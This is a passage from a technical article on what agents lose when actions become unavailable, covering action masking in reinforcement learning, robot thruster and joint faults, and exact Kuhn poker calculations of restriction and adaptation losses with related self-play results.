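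A mask that removes illegal actions has to be part of the policy that the algorithm trains. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) found that PPO sometimes broke down completely when they removed illegal actions only as the agent sampled its moves. PPO is designed to train on data from the policy it is updating, and the filter meant that the data came from a different policy. During training, they instead let the simulator replace illegal choices with random ones.

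### Valid actions that training suppresses

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with training without masks. An agent might have to walk along a corridor to a staircase and then descend. Trying to descend in the corridor achieves nothing, so training makes the agent less likely to try it there. Because the policy shares weights across states, the agent also becomes less likely to descend at the staircase, which it has not reached yet.

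They prove that the decline can be exponential. If the network starts with equal probabilities for n actions, the probability of descending at the unvisited staircase is at most e^(−K)/n, where K sums the effects of all updates so far. An update adds more to K when the network represents the corridor and the staircase similarly. The proof assumes that invalid actions are always worse than some valid one and that the network's representation of each state stays fixed.

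In Craftax, a survival and crafting game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase started at 1/43, or about 2.3%. Without masks, it fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. With masks, it remained between roughly 50% and 100%.

The unmasked agent eventually recovered and finished with a score of 43.9, close to the masked agent's 45.6, so suppression had mostly slowed its learning. But when Zabounidis and colleagues removed the masks after training, the masked agent's score fell to −0.9, because training had not required its network to learn which actions were valid. When they also trained the network to predict validity and used its predictions as the mask, the agent scored 43.2.

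Huang and Ontañón, by contrast, found that their mask-trained agents still behaved usefully without masks. The two studies used different games and networks, so an agent trained with a mask may or may not work without it.

Suppression also suggests that a temporary fault could have lasting effects. If an agent keeps training without a mask while an action doesn't work, it may learn to avoid the action and keep avoiding it after the fault is repaired.

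### Failed thrusters and joints

A dead motor in effect removes an action. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) studied this in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, using a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters and a reaction wheel for turning. The robot had to reach a point up to 3 meters away and stay within 5 centimeters of it for 50 steps. Thrusters could weaken, die or jam open.

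PPO trains a value function alongside the policy to predict the return, and an action becomes more likely if the result beats the prediction. If the value function has no information about a dead thruster, it cannot distinguish a poor action from a good one spoiled by the fault. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez therefore gave it the true state of every thruster during training. The policy never received this information, and the robot does not need the value function after training.

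| Training | What the policy can use | Success with four faults |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | Current observations | 4.8% |
| Faults, uninformed value function | Observations and memory | At most 4.0% |
| Faults, informed value function | Current observations | 66.4% |
| Faults, informed value function | Observations and memory | 70.2% |
| Faults, policy also informed | Observations, memory and true fault state | 82.4% |

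Most of the failures behind the 4.8% success rate were therefore avoidable, since the same damaged robot could succeed 82.4% of the time. But training with faults was not enough, because the policies trained that way with an uninformed value function did no better than the policy trained without faults.

With a single fault, the policy with memory and an informed value function succeeded every time, even when the thruster was dead. With four faults, it succeeded 96.2% of the time when the thrusters were weakened but 52.2% when they were dead. Even a policy that knew which four were dead succeeded only 80.1% of the time. Like the detour, spare thrusters let the robot compensate for a lost action, but it can run out of them.

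Unlike that study, *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) tested a physical robot, a 68-kilogram four-legged machine called Kyon whose joints suddenly lost power. The robot's policy infers faults from recent readings of its movement and can change the timing of its steps.

A joint can also lock. *FT-WBC* (2026), which studies legged robots that carry an arm, models this by keeping the joint's commanded position within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of a fixed angle. Training used mainly weakened joints, and the tests added locked ones without retraining.

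### Gaps in a continuous range

When actions are continuous quantities, such as torques, a mask excludes regions of the action space instead of removing individual actions. The simplest masks allow an interval and rescale the policy's output to fit inside it. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends this to more complicated shapes, for example to keep a robot's actions safe or within the limits of its power supply.

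Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, tested how well algorithms learn when the valid actions lie in separate regions and any action outside them has no effect. They compared their own algorithm, Q3C, with TD3 and the older NAF. Each algorithm trained under the restriction from the start, so the comparison does not measure the immediate loss when the restriction is imposed on a policy trained without it.

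| Robot | Algorithm | All actions | Restricted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 9,985 | 2,277 |
| HalfCheetah | Q3C | 9,469 | 4,358 |
| HalfCheetah | NAF | 3,532 | 4,867 |
| Hopper | TD3 | 3,113 | 1,407 |
| Hopper | Q3C | 3,206 | 1,974 |
| Hopper | NAF | 501 | 462 |

TD3 lost 77% of its score on HalfCheetah. The restriction cannot explain the whole loss, because the other two algorithms scored about twice as much as TD3 with the same actions available. TD3 improves its policy by following the slope of its Q estimates, so it can settle on a local maximum and miss a better action. Q3C instead learns a set of candidate actions for each state and picks the one with the highest estimate.

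The results varied widely between runs, and the restricted versions of Q3C trained for two to three times as many steps as the unrestricted ones. NAF's higher score under the restriction may also be partly due to longer training. A score after retraining reflects only the policy the algorithm found, and the best policy for the remaining actions may lose much less.

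## How an adapting opponent enlarges the loss

Retraining can recover part of the loss when an action is unavailable, but in a game the opponent can learn too. Kuhn poker is small enough that we can calculate exactly how much the opponent's learning adds to the loss.

### A player who can only check and fold

As in the earlier example, the first player can only check and fold. The second player starts with the optimal strategy for the full game, which after a check is to bet every king, bluff with one jack in three and check every queen. Later, the second player learns to bet every hand. The table shows the first player's average payoff in chips for each deal.

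| First player | Second player | Before the removal | After it, same opponent | After it, opponent always bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 | +1/3 | −1 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 | −1 | −1 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 | +1/3 | −1 |
| King | Queen | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | | −1/18 | −2/9 | −1 |

The restriction loss of 1/6, from −1/18 to −2/9, comes entirely from the deal in which the first player has the king and the second player has the jack. The first player used to win 2 chips by calling a bluff, but now folds the winning hand. Being unable to call with the queen makes no difference on average, because the first player does worse against the jack and better against the king by the same amount.

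The second player's old strategy is far too cautious against a first player who never calls. The second player checks two-thirds of the time with a jack and always with a queen, then loses the showdown whenever the first player has the higher card, although a bet would have won every one of those hands.

Let b be the probability that the second player bets with a jack after a check, and q the same probability for a queen. In three of the six deals the second player has the higher card, and the forced player loses 1 chip whatever happens. In the other three, the forced player wins 1 chip if the second player checks and loses 1 if the second player bets. Averaging over the six deals gives

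forced player's payoff = −(2b + q)/3.

With b = 1/3 and q = 0, this payoff is −2/9. It falls to −2/3 if the second player bluffs with every jack, and to −1 if they also bet every queen. The adaptation loss is therefore 7/9, more than four times the restriction loss. The payoff falls linearly as either probability rises, so the second player always gains by betting more often.

The formula also explains why learning agents stop slightly short of −1. An opponent that picks its action at random 15% of the time bets 92.5% of its jacks and queens, which gives −0.925. Kujur measured −0.926 in self-play with the same 15% randomness.

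Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, calculated some of the same figures for a set of test opponents. Against a player who always checks and folds, an optimal second player wins 0.2222 chips per hand and a best response wins 1. They also calculated that a best response wins 1/3 of a chip per hand from a player who always bets. From the first seat, that best response is to check every hand, then call with a king or queen and fold a jack. A second player who always bets therefore wins a chip per hand from an opponent who cannot call, but loses a third of a chip per hand to one who can call and plays this best response.

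### A call that seems to be worth nothing

Taking away every bet and call is a drastic restriction. A much smaller one can leave the player's results unchanged until the opponent adapts.

In the simplest optimal strategy Kuhn found for the first player, that player always opens with a check. Requiring the opening check therefore leaves the value of the game at −1/18. If a second rule forbids the first player from calling with a queen, the player can still call with a king.

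When the first player has the queen and an optimal second player bets, the second player has the king three times in four and the jack one time in four. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for an average of 2 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −1. Since calling and folding earn the same, a first player who always folds the queen still averages −1/18, so the restriction loss is zero.

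But the second player can now bluff more. After a check, a second player with the jack is equally likely to be facing the queen or the king, and checking loses 1 chip in either case. If the first player calls with the queen one time in three, a bluff breaks even on average against the queen and loses 2 chips against the king, for an overall average of −1, the same as checking. If the first player never calls with the queen, a bluff wins 1 chip against it, and the overall average rises to −1/2. An adapting opponent therefore always bluffs with the jack.

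If b is again the probability of a bluff with the jack, and c is the probability that the first player calls with the queen, the six deals give

first player's payoff = (3bc − b − c)/6.

When b = 1/3, this equals −1/18 for every value of c, so the first player's results against the old opponent don't show that the call matters. When c = 1/3, it equals −1/18 for every value of b, so the second player gains nothing by bluffing more. But when c = 0, the payoff is −b/6, which falls to −1/6 once the second player bluffs with every jack. The entire loss of 1/9 is adaptation loss. The call is valuable because it makes extra bluffs unprofitable, even though it wins nothing itself.

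The first player now loses three times as much per hand as before. The loss is not catastrophic, because it is only about 12% of the way from the value of the game to the payoff from giving up. The first player can still call with the king, so a bluff with the jack loses an extra chip half the time and betting with the queen is pointless. The loss would be smaller if the first player could bet first, because sometimes opening with a bet on the queen would partly make up for the missing call.

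The loss from removing the call also depends on the size of the bet. Kuhn solved versions of the game with different stakes. With an ante of 1 chip and a bet of 2, an optimal first player never calls with the queen, and the value of the game is 0. The opponent's bluff then loses so much against the king that it gains nothing overall, even if the first player always folds the queen. Removing the call therefore causes no loss, whatever the opponent learns. For a bet of B chips, with B between 1 and 2, the same deal-by-deal calculation gives a loss of (2 − B)/(3(2 + B)), which is 1/9 when the bet is 1 chip and 1/21 when it is 1.5.

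Calling and folding earn equal payoffs because the optimal strategy mixes them. In any zero-sum game, all the actions that an optimal strategy mixes at an information set earn the same payoff against an optimal opponent. Removing one of them doesn't lower the payoff against that opponent as long as another remains. In matching pennies, an experimenter who removed heads in one test and tails in another, both against an opponent who chooses at random, would conclude that neither action matters.

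One test opponent in Murgoci and colleagues' calculations has a similar weakness. It bets and calls only with the king. An optimal player breaks even against it on average over the two seats, just as it would against another optimal player, whereas a best response wins 0.25 chips per hand.

### Only one side adapts

In the full game, each player's learning limits what the other can gain. Bluffing more helps the second player only while the first player calls with fewer than one queen in three. Calling more helps the first player only while the second player bluffs with more than one jack in three. If the second player bluffs too much, the first player can learn to call more often, and the extra bluffs stop helping. Their strategies may cycle without converging, but each player can counter any advantage the other gains. If the first player is no longer allowed to call, it loses this way to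 counter bluffs, while the second player still has a reason to bluff.

Kujur attributes the heavy losses in self-play to "co-adaptation", which normally means that both sides learn in response to each other. The term is misleading when no bets or calls are left, because the forced player has no decisions to make and only the opponent adapts. The opponent then faces the single-agent learning problem that Timbers and colleagues describe.

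Much the same is true when the first player can no longer call with the queen. That player has decisions left to make with the king and the jack, but the right choices are still to call with the king and fold the jack, so again only the opponent has something new to learn.

Kujur proves that the opponent's task becomes easy when the forced player has no choices left. The best response does not need to randomize, and a program can find it by working backwards from the end of the game, in time proportional to the number of possible endings. If the opponent uses Q-learning, keeps exploring and reduces its learning rate suitably, its estimates converge to the correct values, so it will reliably learn to exploit the forced player.

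Kujur also calls the best response unique, which is slightly too strong. Against a player who always checks and folds, the second player wins 1 chip with a king whether they bet or check, so they only need to learn to bet with the other two cards.

The opponent may not need more training to adapt. Murgoci and colleagues built AlphaExploitem, a neural network that adjusts its play using a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. They trained it partly against seven flawed Kuhn poker players, including the one that always folds. Optimal play wins an average of 0.08 chips per hand from these seven, and best responses would win 0.41. AlphaExploitem won about 0.38, but only 0.09 when the researchers hid the record of earlier hands.

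AlphaExploitem won 0.10 of a possible 0.20 chips per hand against seven other players that it had not met in training. An opponent that has prepared for a weakness can therefore inflict most of the adaptation loss without retraining, while an opponent that has not prepared for it may inflict only part of that loss.

### Fewer actions never raise the value

Let X be the set of strategies available to the first player, Y the set available to the opponent, and u(x, y) the first player's expected payoff when they play x and the opponent plays y. The value of the game to the first player is

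v(X) = max over x in X of [min over y in Y of u(x, y)].

The minimum is what x earns against the opponent's best response to it. Removing some of the first player's actions shrinks X but does not change Y or the worst-case payoff of any remaining strategy. The value is the highest worst-case payoff in X, so it cannot rise when actions are removed. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, use this argument to prove that giving a player more actions never makes their optimal strategy more exploitable, provided the opponent keeps every action.

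Losing information has a similar effect. A player who cannot tell a queen from a jack has to treat both cards alike, which leaves fewer strategies to choose from. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) gives a proof for this case.

The value stays the same only if at least one optimal strategy remains available after the removal, as it does when the first player can no longer bet first. Avoiding a restriction loss is easier because it requires only that a best response to the old opponent remain available. When a player can no longer call with a queen, or play heads in matching pennies, a best response remains but no optimal strategy does, so the entire loss appears only after the opponent adapts.

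A test against a frozen optimal opponent can mislead for the same reason. If the restricted player makes the best use of its remaining actions, the measured loss never exceeds the loss in value, and it can be zero even when the loss in value is large.

Removing actions can still improve a particular player's results. A beginner who sometimes calls with a jack would do better if the rules prohibited it, even though the value of the game would not change.

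The rule also applies only to zero-sum games. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, but may win because the other driver must now swerve instead. This works because both drivers want to avoid a crash. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who knows about a restriction will use it only to reduce the restricted player's payoff.

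The value of the restricted game is also the most that any training method can guarantee. That value is −1 for a player who can only check and fold, and −1/6 for a player who must open with a check and cannot call with the queen. Either player may earn more while the opponent is still learning, or if the opponent plays badly.

### Exploitability in the full game and the restricted game

Always checking and folding has an exploitability of 17/18 in the full game but zero in the restricted one, and a simple equation connects the two figures. If v is the value of the full game, v′ the value of the restricted game and w what a strategy earns against its best response, then

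v − w = (v − v′) + (v′ − w).

Here v − w is the strategy's exploitability in the full game. Of this, v − v′ is the unavoidable loss from the missing actions. The rest, v′ − w, is the strategy's exploitability in the restricted game, which the player could eliminate by using the remaining actions better.

| Actions removed from the first player | First player's strategy | Full-game exploitability | Unavoidable cost | Restricted-game exploitability |
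|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bets and calls | Always check and fold | 17/18 | 17/18 | 0 |
| Opening bets and the queen's call | Call only with the king | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Opening bets and the queen's call | Always check and fold | 17/18 | 1/9 | 5/6 |

A player who always checks and folds loses 1 chip per hand against a best response, whether all bets and calls are missing or the player can still call with the king. Full-game exploitability alone therefore cannot distinguish these two cases, although they need different remedies. In the first, only restoring some of the missing actions can help. In the second, more training could recover 5/6 of a chip.

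Among the strategies a restricted player can still use, an optimal strategy of the restricted game is the least exploitable in the full game. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) notes this for players who lose information. The result holds only if the opponent keeps every option in the game used for planning.

Waugh and colleagues use a small zero-sum game to show what can go wrong otherwise. One player chooses A or B, the opponent chooses a, b, c or d, and the table gives the first player's payoff.

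| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

The value of the full game is 16/3, which the first player can guarantee by choosing B with probability 8/9 and A otherwise. Suppose the first player plans for an opponent who can only choose c. If B is their only action, they earn 5, which is also the least B can earn in the full game. If they can also choose A, they switch to it because it earns 8 against c. A has zero exploitability in this smaller game, but in the full game it earns nothing if the opponent chooses d. Adding A therefore raises the value of the smaller game from 5 to 8 but lowers the payoff that the player's strategy guarantees in the full game from 5 to 0.

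Waugh and colleagues found the same effect in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. In their no-limit version, each player starts with 12 chips and can choose from 12 bet sizes. They computed an optimal strategy for a first player who could only bet all-in, against an opponent who could use every bet size. That strategy's exploitability in the full game was just 0.0057 chips per hand. The all-in bet was evidently a good substitute for the others, even against a best response.

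They also computed a strategy for a first player who had every bet size but planned for an opponent with only two, a pot-sized bet and all-in. Its exploitability in the full game was 0.39 chips per hand, almost 70 times as high. In this game, underestimating the opponent's options made the player far more exploitable than losing most of their own bet sizes did.

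## When the loss grows gradually and when it jumps

In Kuhn poker, a first player who can never bet or call eventually loses one chip per hand, while one who is missing only the opening bet and the call with a queen loses 1/6 of a chip. Whether the loss grows gradually or jumps depends on how the actions become unavailable. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for a first player who makes the best use of the remaining actions and a second player who has fully adapted.

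### Two removals that cost little on their own

The table shows what the first player loses without the opening bet, without calls, and without either.

| Removed from the first player | Value of the game | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1/18 | 0 |
| The opening bet | −1/18 | 0 |
| All calls | −1/9 | 1/18 |
| The opening bet and all calls | −1 | 17/18 |

Removing both costs 17 times as much as the two separate losses added together.

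If the first player cannot call, the opponent can answer any check with a bet and win the ante. The first player therefore opens with a bet on every king, every queen and one jack in three. An optimal first player in the full game never bets the queen, but here a player who checks it must fold it to any bet. The opponent's best reply to a bet is to call with every king and one queen in three. With the jack, the first player then averages −2/3 against a queen and −4/3 against a king; with the queen, +1 against a jack and −2 against a king; and with the king, +1 against a jack and +4/3 against a queen. These six payoffs add up to −2/3, an average of −1/9 per hand.

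The first player now checks and folds only two-thirds of their jacks, which is 2/9 of all hands. If they also can't open with a bet, they have to check and fold every hand.

The bet and the call are substitutes, much like the bridge and the detour in the delivery example, so each can compensate for the loss of the other. This is harder to see than with roads because a bet and a call come at different points in the hand and serve different purposes. Someone who tested the removals one at a time would find a loss of at most 1/18 and might conclude that the player was robust.

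### Keeping a single call

Now suppose the first player cannot open with a bet but can still call with one particular card. Let x be the probability of calling with the king and y the probability of calling with the queen. Let b be the probability that the opponent bets a jack after a check, and d the same for a queen. The opponent may as well bet every king, and the first player should never call with a jack, which cannot win. Adding up the six deals gives

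first player's payoff = [−y + b(3x + 3y − 4) + d(3x − 2)]/6.

With x = y = 0, this is the payoff of a player who can only check and fold.

| Card that can still call | Value of the game | Share of the 17/18 recovered | How often the decision comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | 0% | 1/3 of hands |
| Queen | −2/3 | 35% | 1/3 of hands |
| King | −1/6 | 88% | 1/6 of hands |

The player has only one real decision left in each row, yet the value ranges from total loss to nearly that of normal play. Calling with the jack is worthless because it only loses a second chip.

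Calling with a queen helps a little. The opponent still bets every hand, so the first player gains 3 chips by calling against a jack (winning 2 instead of losing 1) and loses 1 more by calling against a king, a net gain of 2 chips over six deals, or 1/3 of a chip per hand. Calling with a king gains 3 chips against a jack, because the opponent still bluffs with it, and 2 against a queen, because the opponent stops betting with it. Calling with a king is the most valuable of the three decisions, but it comes up least often because the opponent bets less.

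Counting the remaining decisions therefore can't predict the loss, and weighting them by how often play reaches them would rank the king's call last. Kujur reports that keeping a single decision prevented collapse in self-play, but in those Kuhn poker trials the player could still call with any of the three cards. The supporting proof also requires the retained decision to be worth more than the forced action, which rules out the jack's call. Kujur later refined the approach to weight decisions by their value as well as how often play reaches them.

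The value of a decision also depends on which other decisions are available. Calling with the queen is worth 1/3 of a chip on its own but only 1/9 when calling with the king is also allowed.

### A call that works some of the time

Instead of removing the call outright, suppose it is available in a fraction c of hands, and the opponent cannot tell which. The opening bet is still missing. The first player can then call with any card at most a fraction c of the time, so x and y cannot exceed c. The value of the game is

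- −2/9 + c/6 if c is at least 2/3;
- −1 + 4c/3 if c is at most 2/3.

The table compares this value with the payoff against an opponent who sticks to the old optimal strategy.

| Call available (c) | Against an adapted opponent | Against the old opponent | Loss to the adapted opponent, as a share of 17/18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.056 | −0.056 | 0% |
| 0.9 | −0.072 | −0.072 | 2% |
| 2/3 | −0.111 | −0.111 | 6% |
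| 0.5 | −0.333 | −0.139 | 29% |
| 0.1 | −0.867 | −0.206 | 86% |
| 0 | −1 | −0.222 | 100% |

There is no jump anywhere. There is a kink at c = 2/3, below which the loss grows eight times as fast.

Above the kink, the first player can make up for missed calls with the king by calling more often with the queen. A bluff with the jack gains nothing as long as the calling probabilities x and y add up to at least 4/3. At c = 1, the player has to call with every king and a third of queens, and at c = 0.9, with 90% of kings and 43% of queens. At c = 2/3, the player is already calling with both cards whenever possible and can't call more often.

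The opponent also starts betting queens at the same point. Against a player holding a king, betting a queen wins 1 chip if that player folds and loses 2 if they call, while checking loses 1. Betting is therefore better when the player calls with a king less than two-thirds of the time. Just above the kink, the opponent bluffs with one jack in three and never bets a queen, while just below it the opponent bets every hand.

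The opponent's behavior therefore jumps at the kink, but the payoff doesn't, because the cautious and aggressive strategies earn the same there. *Lectures on Parametric Optimization* (Still, 2018) gives a similar rule of thumb that the best achievable value often varies more smoothly than the solution that achieves it.

The adaptation loss also begins at the kink, c = 2/3. At or above that value, an adapting opponent does no better than the old one, so the whole loss is restriction loss. Below it, the adaptation loss is 7/9 − 7c/6, which reaches the earlier value of 7/9 at c = 0, when the call is removed.

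This curve is graceful in some places and not in others. The loss is 1/18 when the call is missing in a third of hands and 1/2 when it is missing in two-thirds. Doubling the severity makes the loss nine times as large, which fails the test of proportion. But no small further change takes the player from a tolerable result to the payoff from giving up.

These figures assume that the first player relearns. A player who still calls with one queen in three when the call is available no longer calls often enough to deter bluffs. At c = 0.9, that player averages −0.117 instead of −0.072, which makes the loss from the restriction more than three times as large.

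Kujur also tested partial removal, with an action missing in half of the hands, and measured a payoff of −0.049. But the action was the opening bet, and removing it completely does not lower the payoff, so the trial could not reveal a curve like this one.

### Why the value cannot jump

As in poker, the loss grows without jumping in other zero-sum games with limits on action probabilities, because these games are linear programs, meaning problems of maximizing or minimizing a linear expression under linear constraints.

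Ren, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Attacker–Defender Game Model with Constrained Strategies*, set up such a program for attacks on a high-speed rail network. An attacker picks a group of stations, and the further apart they are, the lower the maximum probability with which the attacker may choose that group. If pᵢ is the probability of action i, αᵢ its cap and aᵢⱼ the payoff when the opponent chooses j, the program is to maximize z subject to

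- Σ aᵢⱼpᵢ ≥ z for every opponent action j;
- pᵢ ≤ αᵢ for every action i;
- Σ pᵢ = 1, with no pᵢ below zero.

The constraints in the first line make z a payoff that the player can guarantee.

For Kuhn poker without the opening bet, the program has only three unknowns. With z standing for six times the guaranteed payoff, the first player maximizes z subject to

- z ≤ −y, in case the opponent bets neither jacks nor queens;
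- z ≤ 3x + 2y − 4, in case the opponent bets jacks but not queens;
- z ≤ 3x − y − 2, in case the opponent bets queens but not jacks;
- z ≤ 6x + 2y − 6, in case the opponent bets both;
- x ≤ c and y ≤ c, with neither below zero.

The availability c appears only in the last line, as a constant on the right-hand side. Berkelaar, Roos and Terlaky (1996) show in *The Optimal Set and Optimal Partition Approach to Linear and Quadratic Programming* that the optimal value of a minimization problem is a continuous, convex and piecewise linear function of a change in the right-hand-side constants. For a maximization problem the signs flip, so the value is concave, and its straight segments can only get steeper as the caps tighten.

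The proof in the lecture slides *Sensitivity Analysis for LPs* uses the dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value as the original. Changing the right-hand side of the original's constraints changes the dual's objective but not its constraints. The dual always has an optimal solution at one of finitely many corner points, and at each corner point its objective is a linear function of that right-hand side. The value of a maximization problem is therefore the minimum of finitely many linear functions.

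In a game, the dual is the opponent's problem, and each linear function gives the most the player can earn against one particular opponent strategy. Two of these functions matter here. The first player can earn at most −2/9 + c/6 against the old optimal strategy, and at most −1 + 4c/3 against an opponent who always bets. At c = 1 the second amount is 1/3 of a chip, which is what a best response wins from a player who always bets. The opponent chooses whichever line is lower, so the first player's earnings can change slope where the lines cross, but they can't jump.

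*Parametric LP Analysis* (Holder, 2010) calls these bends break points. Kuhn poker has one, but according to the slides, their number can in general grow exponentially with the size of the program.

The value changes by at most a constant times the change in the right-hand side, as Still proves. For the call in Kuhn poker, the constant is 4/3, so making the call unavailable in one more hand per hundred costs at most 0.013 chips per hand. Other games can have much larger constants.

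A more useful consequence of concavity is that the loss grows at most in proportion to how often an action is missing, which we can show without linear programming. Suppose an action is missing in 10% of games, and the player knows at the start whether it is missing but the opponent doesn't. The player can use the best strategy for the full game when the action is available and the best strategy for the restricted game when it is missing. This guarantees at least the weighted average of the two games' values, so the loss is at most 10% of the loss from removing the action permanently.

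The player often does better than that because the opponent has to use the same strategy in both kinds of game. If the opponent in Kuhn poker could see whether the call was available, the value would be exactly the weighted average, −1 + 17c/18. At c = 0.9, the opponent's uncertainty reduces the loss from 0.094 to 0.017 chips per hand.

### Several decisions in a row

The argument needs more care when a player makes several decisions in one game. Davis, Waugh and Bowling (2018), in *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints*, describe each strategy by the probabilities of whole sequences of the player's own actions. They put constraints on these sequence probabilities because payoffs are linear in them, but not in the probabilities chosen at each decision.

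The probability of an action at a given decision is a ratio of two sequence probabilities, as *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) spells out. It is the probability of reaching the decision and taking the action, divided by the probability of reaching the decision, counting only the player's own choices. Capping it at c therefore gives the constraint

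sequence probability after the action ≤ c × sequence probability before it.

Here c multiplies an unknown rather than appearing alone on the right-hand side, so the theorem about right-hand sides no longer applies. This problem did not arise in the poker example because a player who cannot open with a bet always checks, so the probability before the call is 1.

The value still can't jump, because payoffs depend continuously on the probabilities at each decision, and a slightly tighter cap forces only a slight change in them. But the value need not be concave, and then the 10% guarantee fails. Suppose an agent earns 1 point if it completes two particular actions in a row, and each is independently available with probability c. It earns c² on average, which is 0.81 when c is 0.9, so a 10% fault reduces the average by 19%. With 100 such actions the average is c¹⁰⁰, the survival probability of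 the walker at the cliff edge, and a 1% fault reduces it by 63%.

If a single draw decided at the start whether all 100 actions would work, a 1% fault would cause a 1% loss. The probability that an action fails at a given moment is the same in both cases, but with a single draw the failures fall in the same few games instead of being spread over nearly all of them.

Linear programs for big games are too large to solve directly, so Davis and colleagues adapted counterfactual regret minimization. This standard method for computing poker strategies repeatedly shifts play towards actions that would have done better. Their version handles any convex constraints on the sequence probabilities, and its error bound shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of iterations. In principle, it could trace curves like the one for Kuhn poker in these larger games.

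### Removing whole actions

A broken motor or a rule change usually removes an action completely. In the linear program, the action's cap then drops straight from 1 to 0, so the player takes the full loss on the curve at once.

*Strategy investments in zero-sum games* (Garcia, Hosseinian and colleagues, 2024) covers the reverse problem, where a player with a limited budget buys actions before the game begins. The probability of action i cannot exceed rᵢ, which is 1 if the player has bought the action and 0 otherwise. Because rᵢ must be 0 or 1, the problem is a mixed-integer program, and the theorem on continuity does not apply.

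In Kuhn poker, six of the first player's actions can be removed one at a time: an opening bet or a call with each of the three cards.

| Order of removal | Loss at each step |
|---|---|
| Three opening bets, then the calls with the jack, queen and king | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/9, 5/6 |
| Three opening bets, then the calls with the king, queen and jack | 0, 0, 0, 11/18, 1/3, 0 |

In the first order, five of the six removals together cause a loss of 1/9 of a chip, and the sixth causes a loss of 5/6. The first four cause no loss, even against an opponent who adapts fully after every step. In the second order, the largest loss comes two steps earlier, and the last removal causes none. The total loss is 17/18 of a chip in both orders.

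This makes it hard to rank actions by importance. Garcia and colleagues give an example with five actions per player, in which the player can also use the budget to remove some of the opponent's actions. When every action is available to both sides, the player's optimal strategy uses action 1 in 47% of games, more than any other. With a budget of 20, the best purchase is actions 2 and 5 and the removal of one opponent action, for a value of 0.14. With a budget of 25, it is only action 1 and the removal of two opponent actions, for a value of 0.15. The two purchases share none of the player's own actions, so an action's worth can't be reliably judged by how often an optimal strategy uses it or by whether the best purchase on a smaller budget includes it.

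Shortcuts, such as choosing whatever brings the largest immediate gain, fell at least 20% short of the best solution on average. Checking every combination finds the best solution. There are only 64 combinations for the first player in Kuhn poker, but the number doubles with each additional action.

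## What self-play experiments found after actions were removed

The losses calculated so far assume that the opponent plays the best response. A learning program might not find that response, because it learns from a limited number of games and makes some of its moves at random. In *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Kujur removed actions from one player halfway through training. In Kuhn poker, the main results match the theory almost exactly. Kujur also proposes that a player collapses when it has no decisions left and is safe while it has at least one, but this rule is less reliable.

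### Removing actions halfway through training

In most trials, a program played 20,000 episodes against itself. An episode is one complete game, which in Kuhn poker means a single hand. After 10,000 episodes, Kujur took one or more actions away from the first player for the rest of the run. Kujur ran each main trial 20 times with different random numbers, and many of the supporting trials five times.

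The main learner used Q-learning and kept its estimates in a table. It normally took the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε, which Kujur set to 0.15, it picked an action at random to keep trying alternatives. For comparison, another program played fixed, nearly optimal strategies for the full game, which it had computed by counterfactual regret minimization.

The table gives the first player's average payoff in chips per hand after the removal.

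| Removed from the first player | Theory, fully adapted opponent | Fixed optimal strategies | Q-learning in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.056 | −0.053 | −0.034 |
| The opening bet | −0.056 | −0.053 | −0.065 |
| All bets and calls | −1 | −0.221 | −0.926 |

Without the opening bet, the Q-learner's average result fell from −0.041 to −0.065 chips per hand. The drop is small but larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.002). An optimal player would lose nothing by giving up that bet, so the learner probably adjusted imperfectly. Without any bets or calls, it lost nearly a chip per hand.

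Two control trials support the view that the opponent's learning caused most of that loss. When the second player kept a fixed optimal strategy, the restricted learner averaged −0.228, close to the theoretical value of −2/9 (−0.222). When Kujur instead stopped all learning at the moment of removal, the average was −0.141.

The second figure looks better for the first player only because the frozen opponent bet jacks and queens less often than an optimal opponent would. The earlier formula for this payoff is −(2b + q)/3, where b and q are the opponent's probabilities of betting a jack and a queen. A payoff of −0.141 means 2b + q averaged about 0.42, compared with 0.67 for an optimal opponent.

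The timing of the removal made no difference. Removing the actions after 3,000, 10,000 or 17,000 episodes gave payoffs of −0.926, −0.927 and −0.925. Once the first player has no choices, the opponent faces the same learning problem no matter when it starts. Giving the two players separate tables made no difference either.

### Why the payoff stops short of −1

The first player loses less than a full chip on average because the opponent sometimes moves at random, as in the earlier calculation for 15% randomness. For any ε, an opponent that has learned to bet every hand still checks with probability ε/2, so the first player's average payoff is −(1 − ε/2). Kujur's trials with different values of ε can be used to check this formula.

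| Learner | ε | Predicted payoff | Measured payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.05 | −0.975 | −0.976 |
| Q-learning | 0.15 | −0.925 | −0.927 |
| Q-learning | 0.30 | −0.850 | −0.853 |
| DQN | 0.15 | −0.925 | −0.923 |
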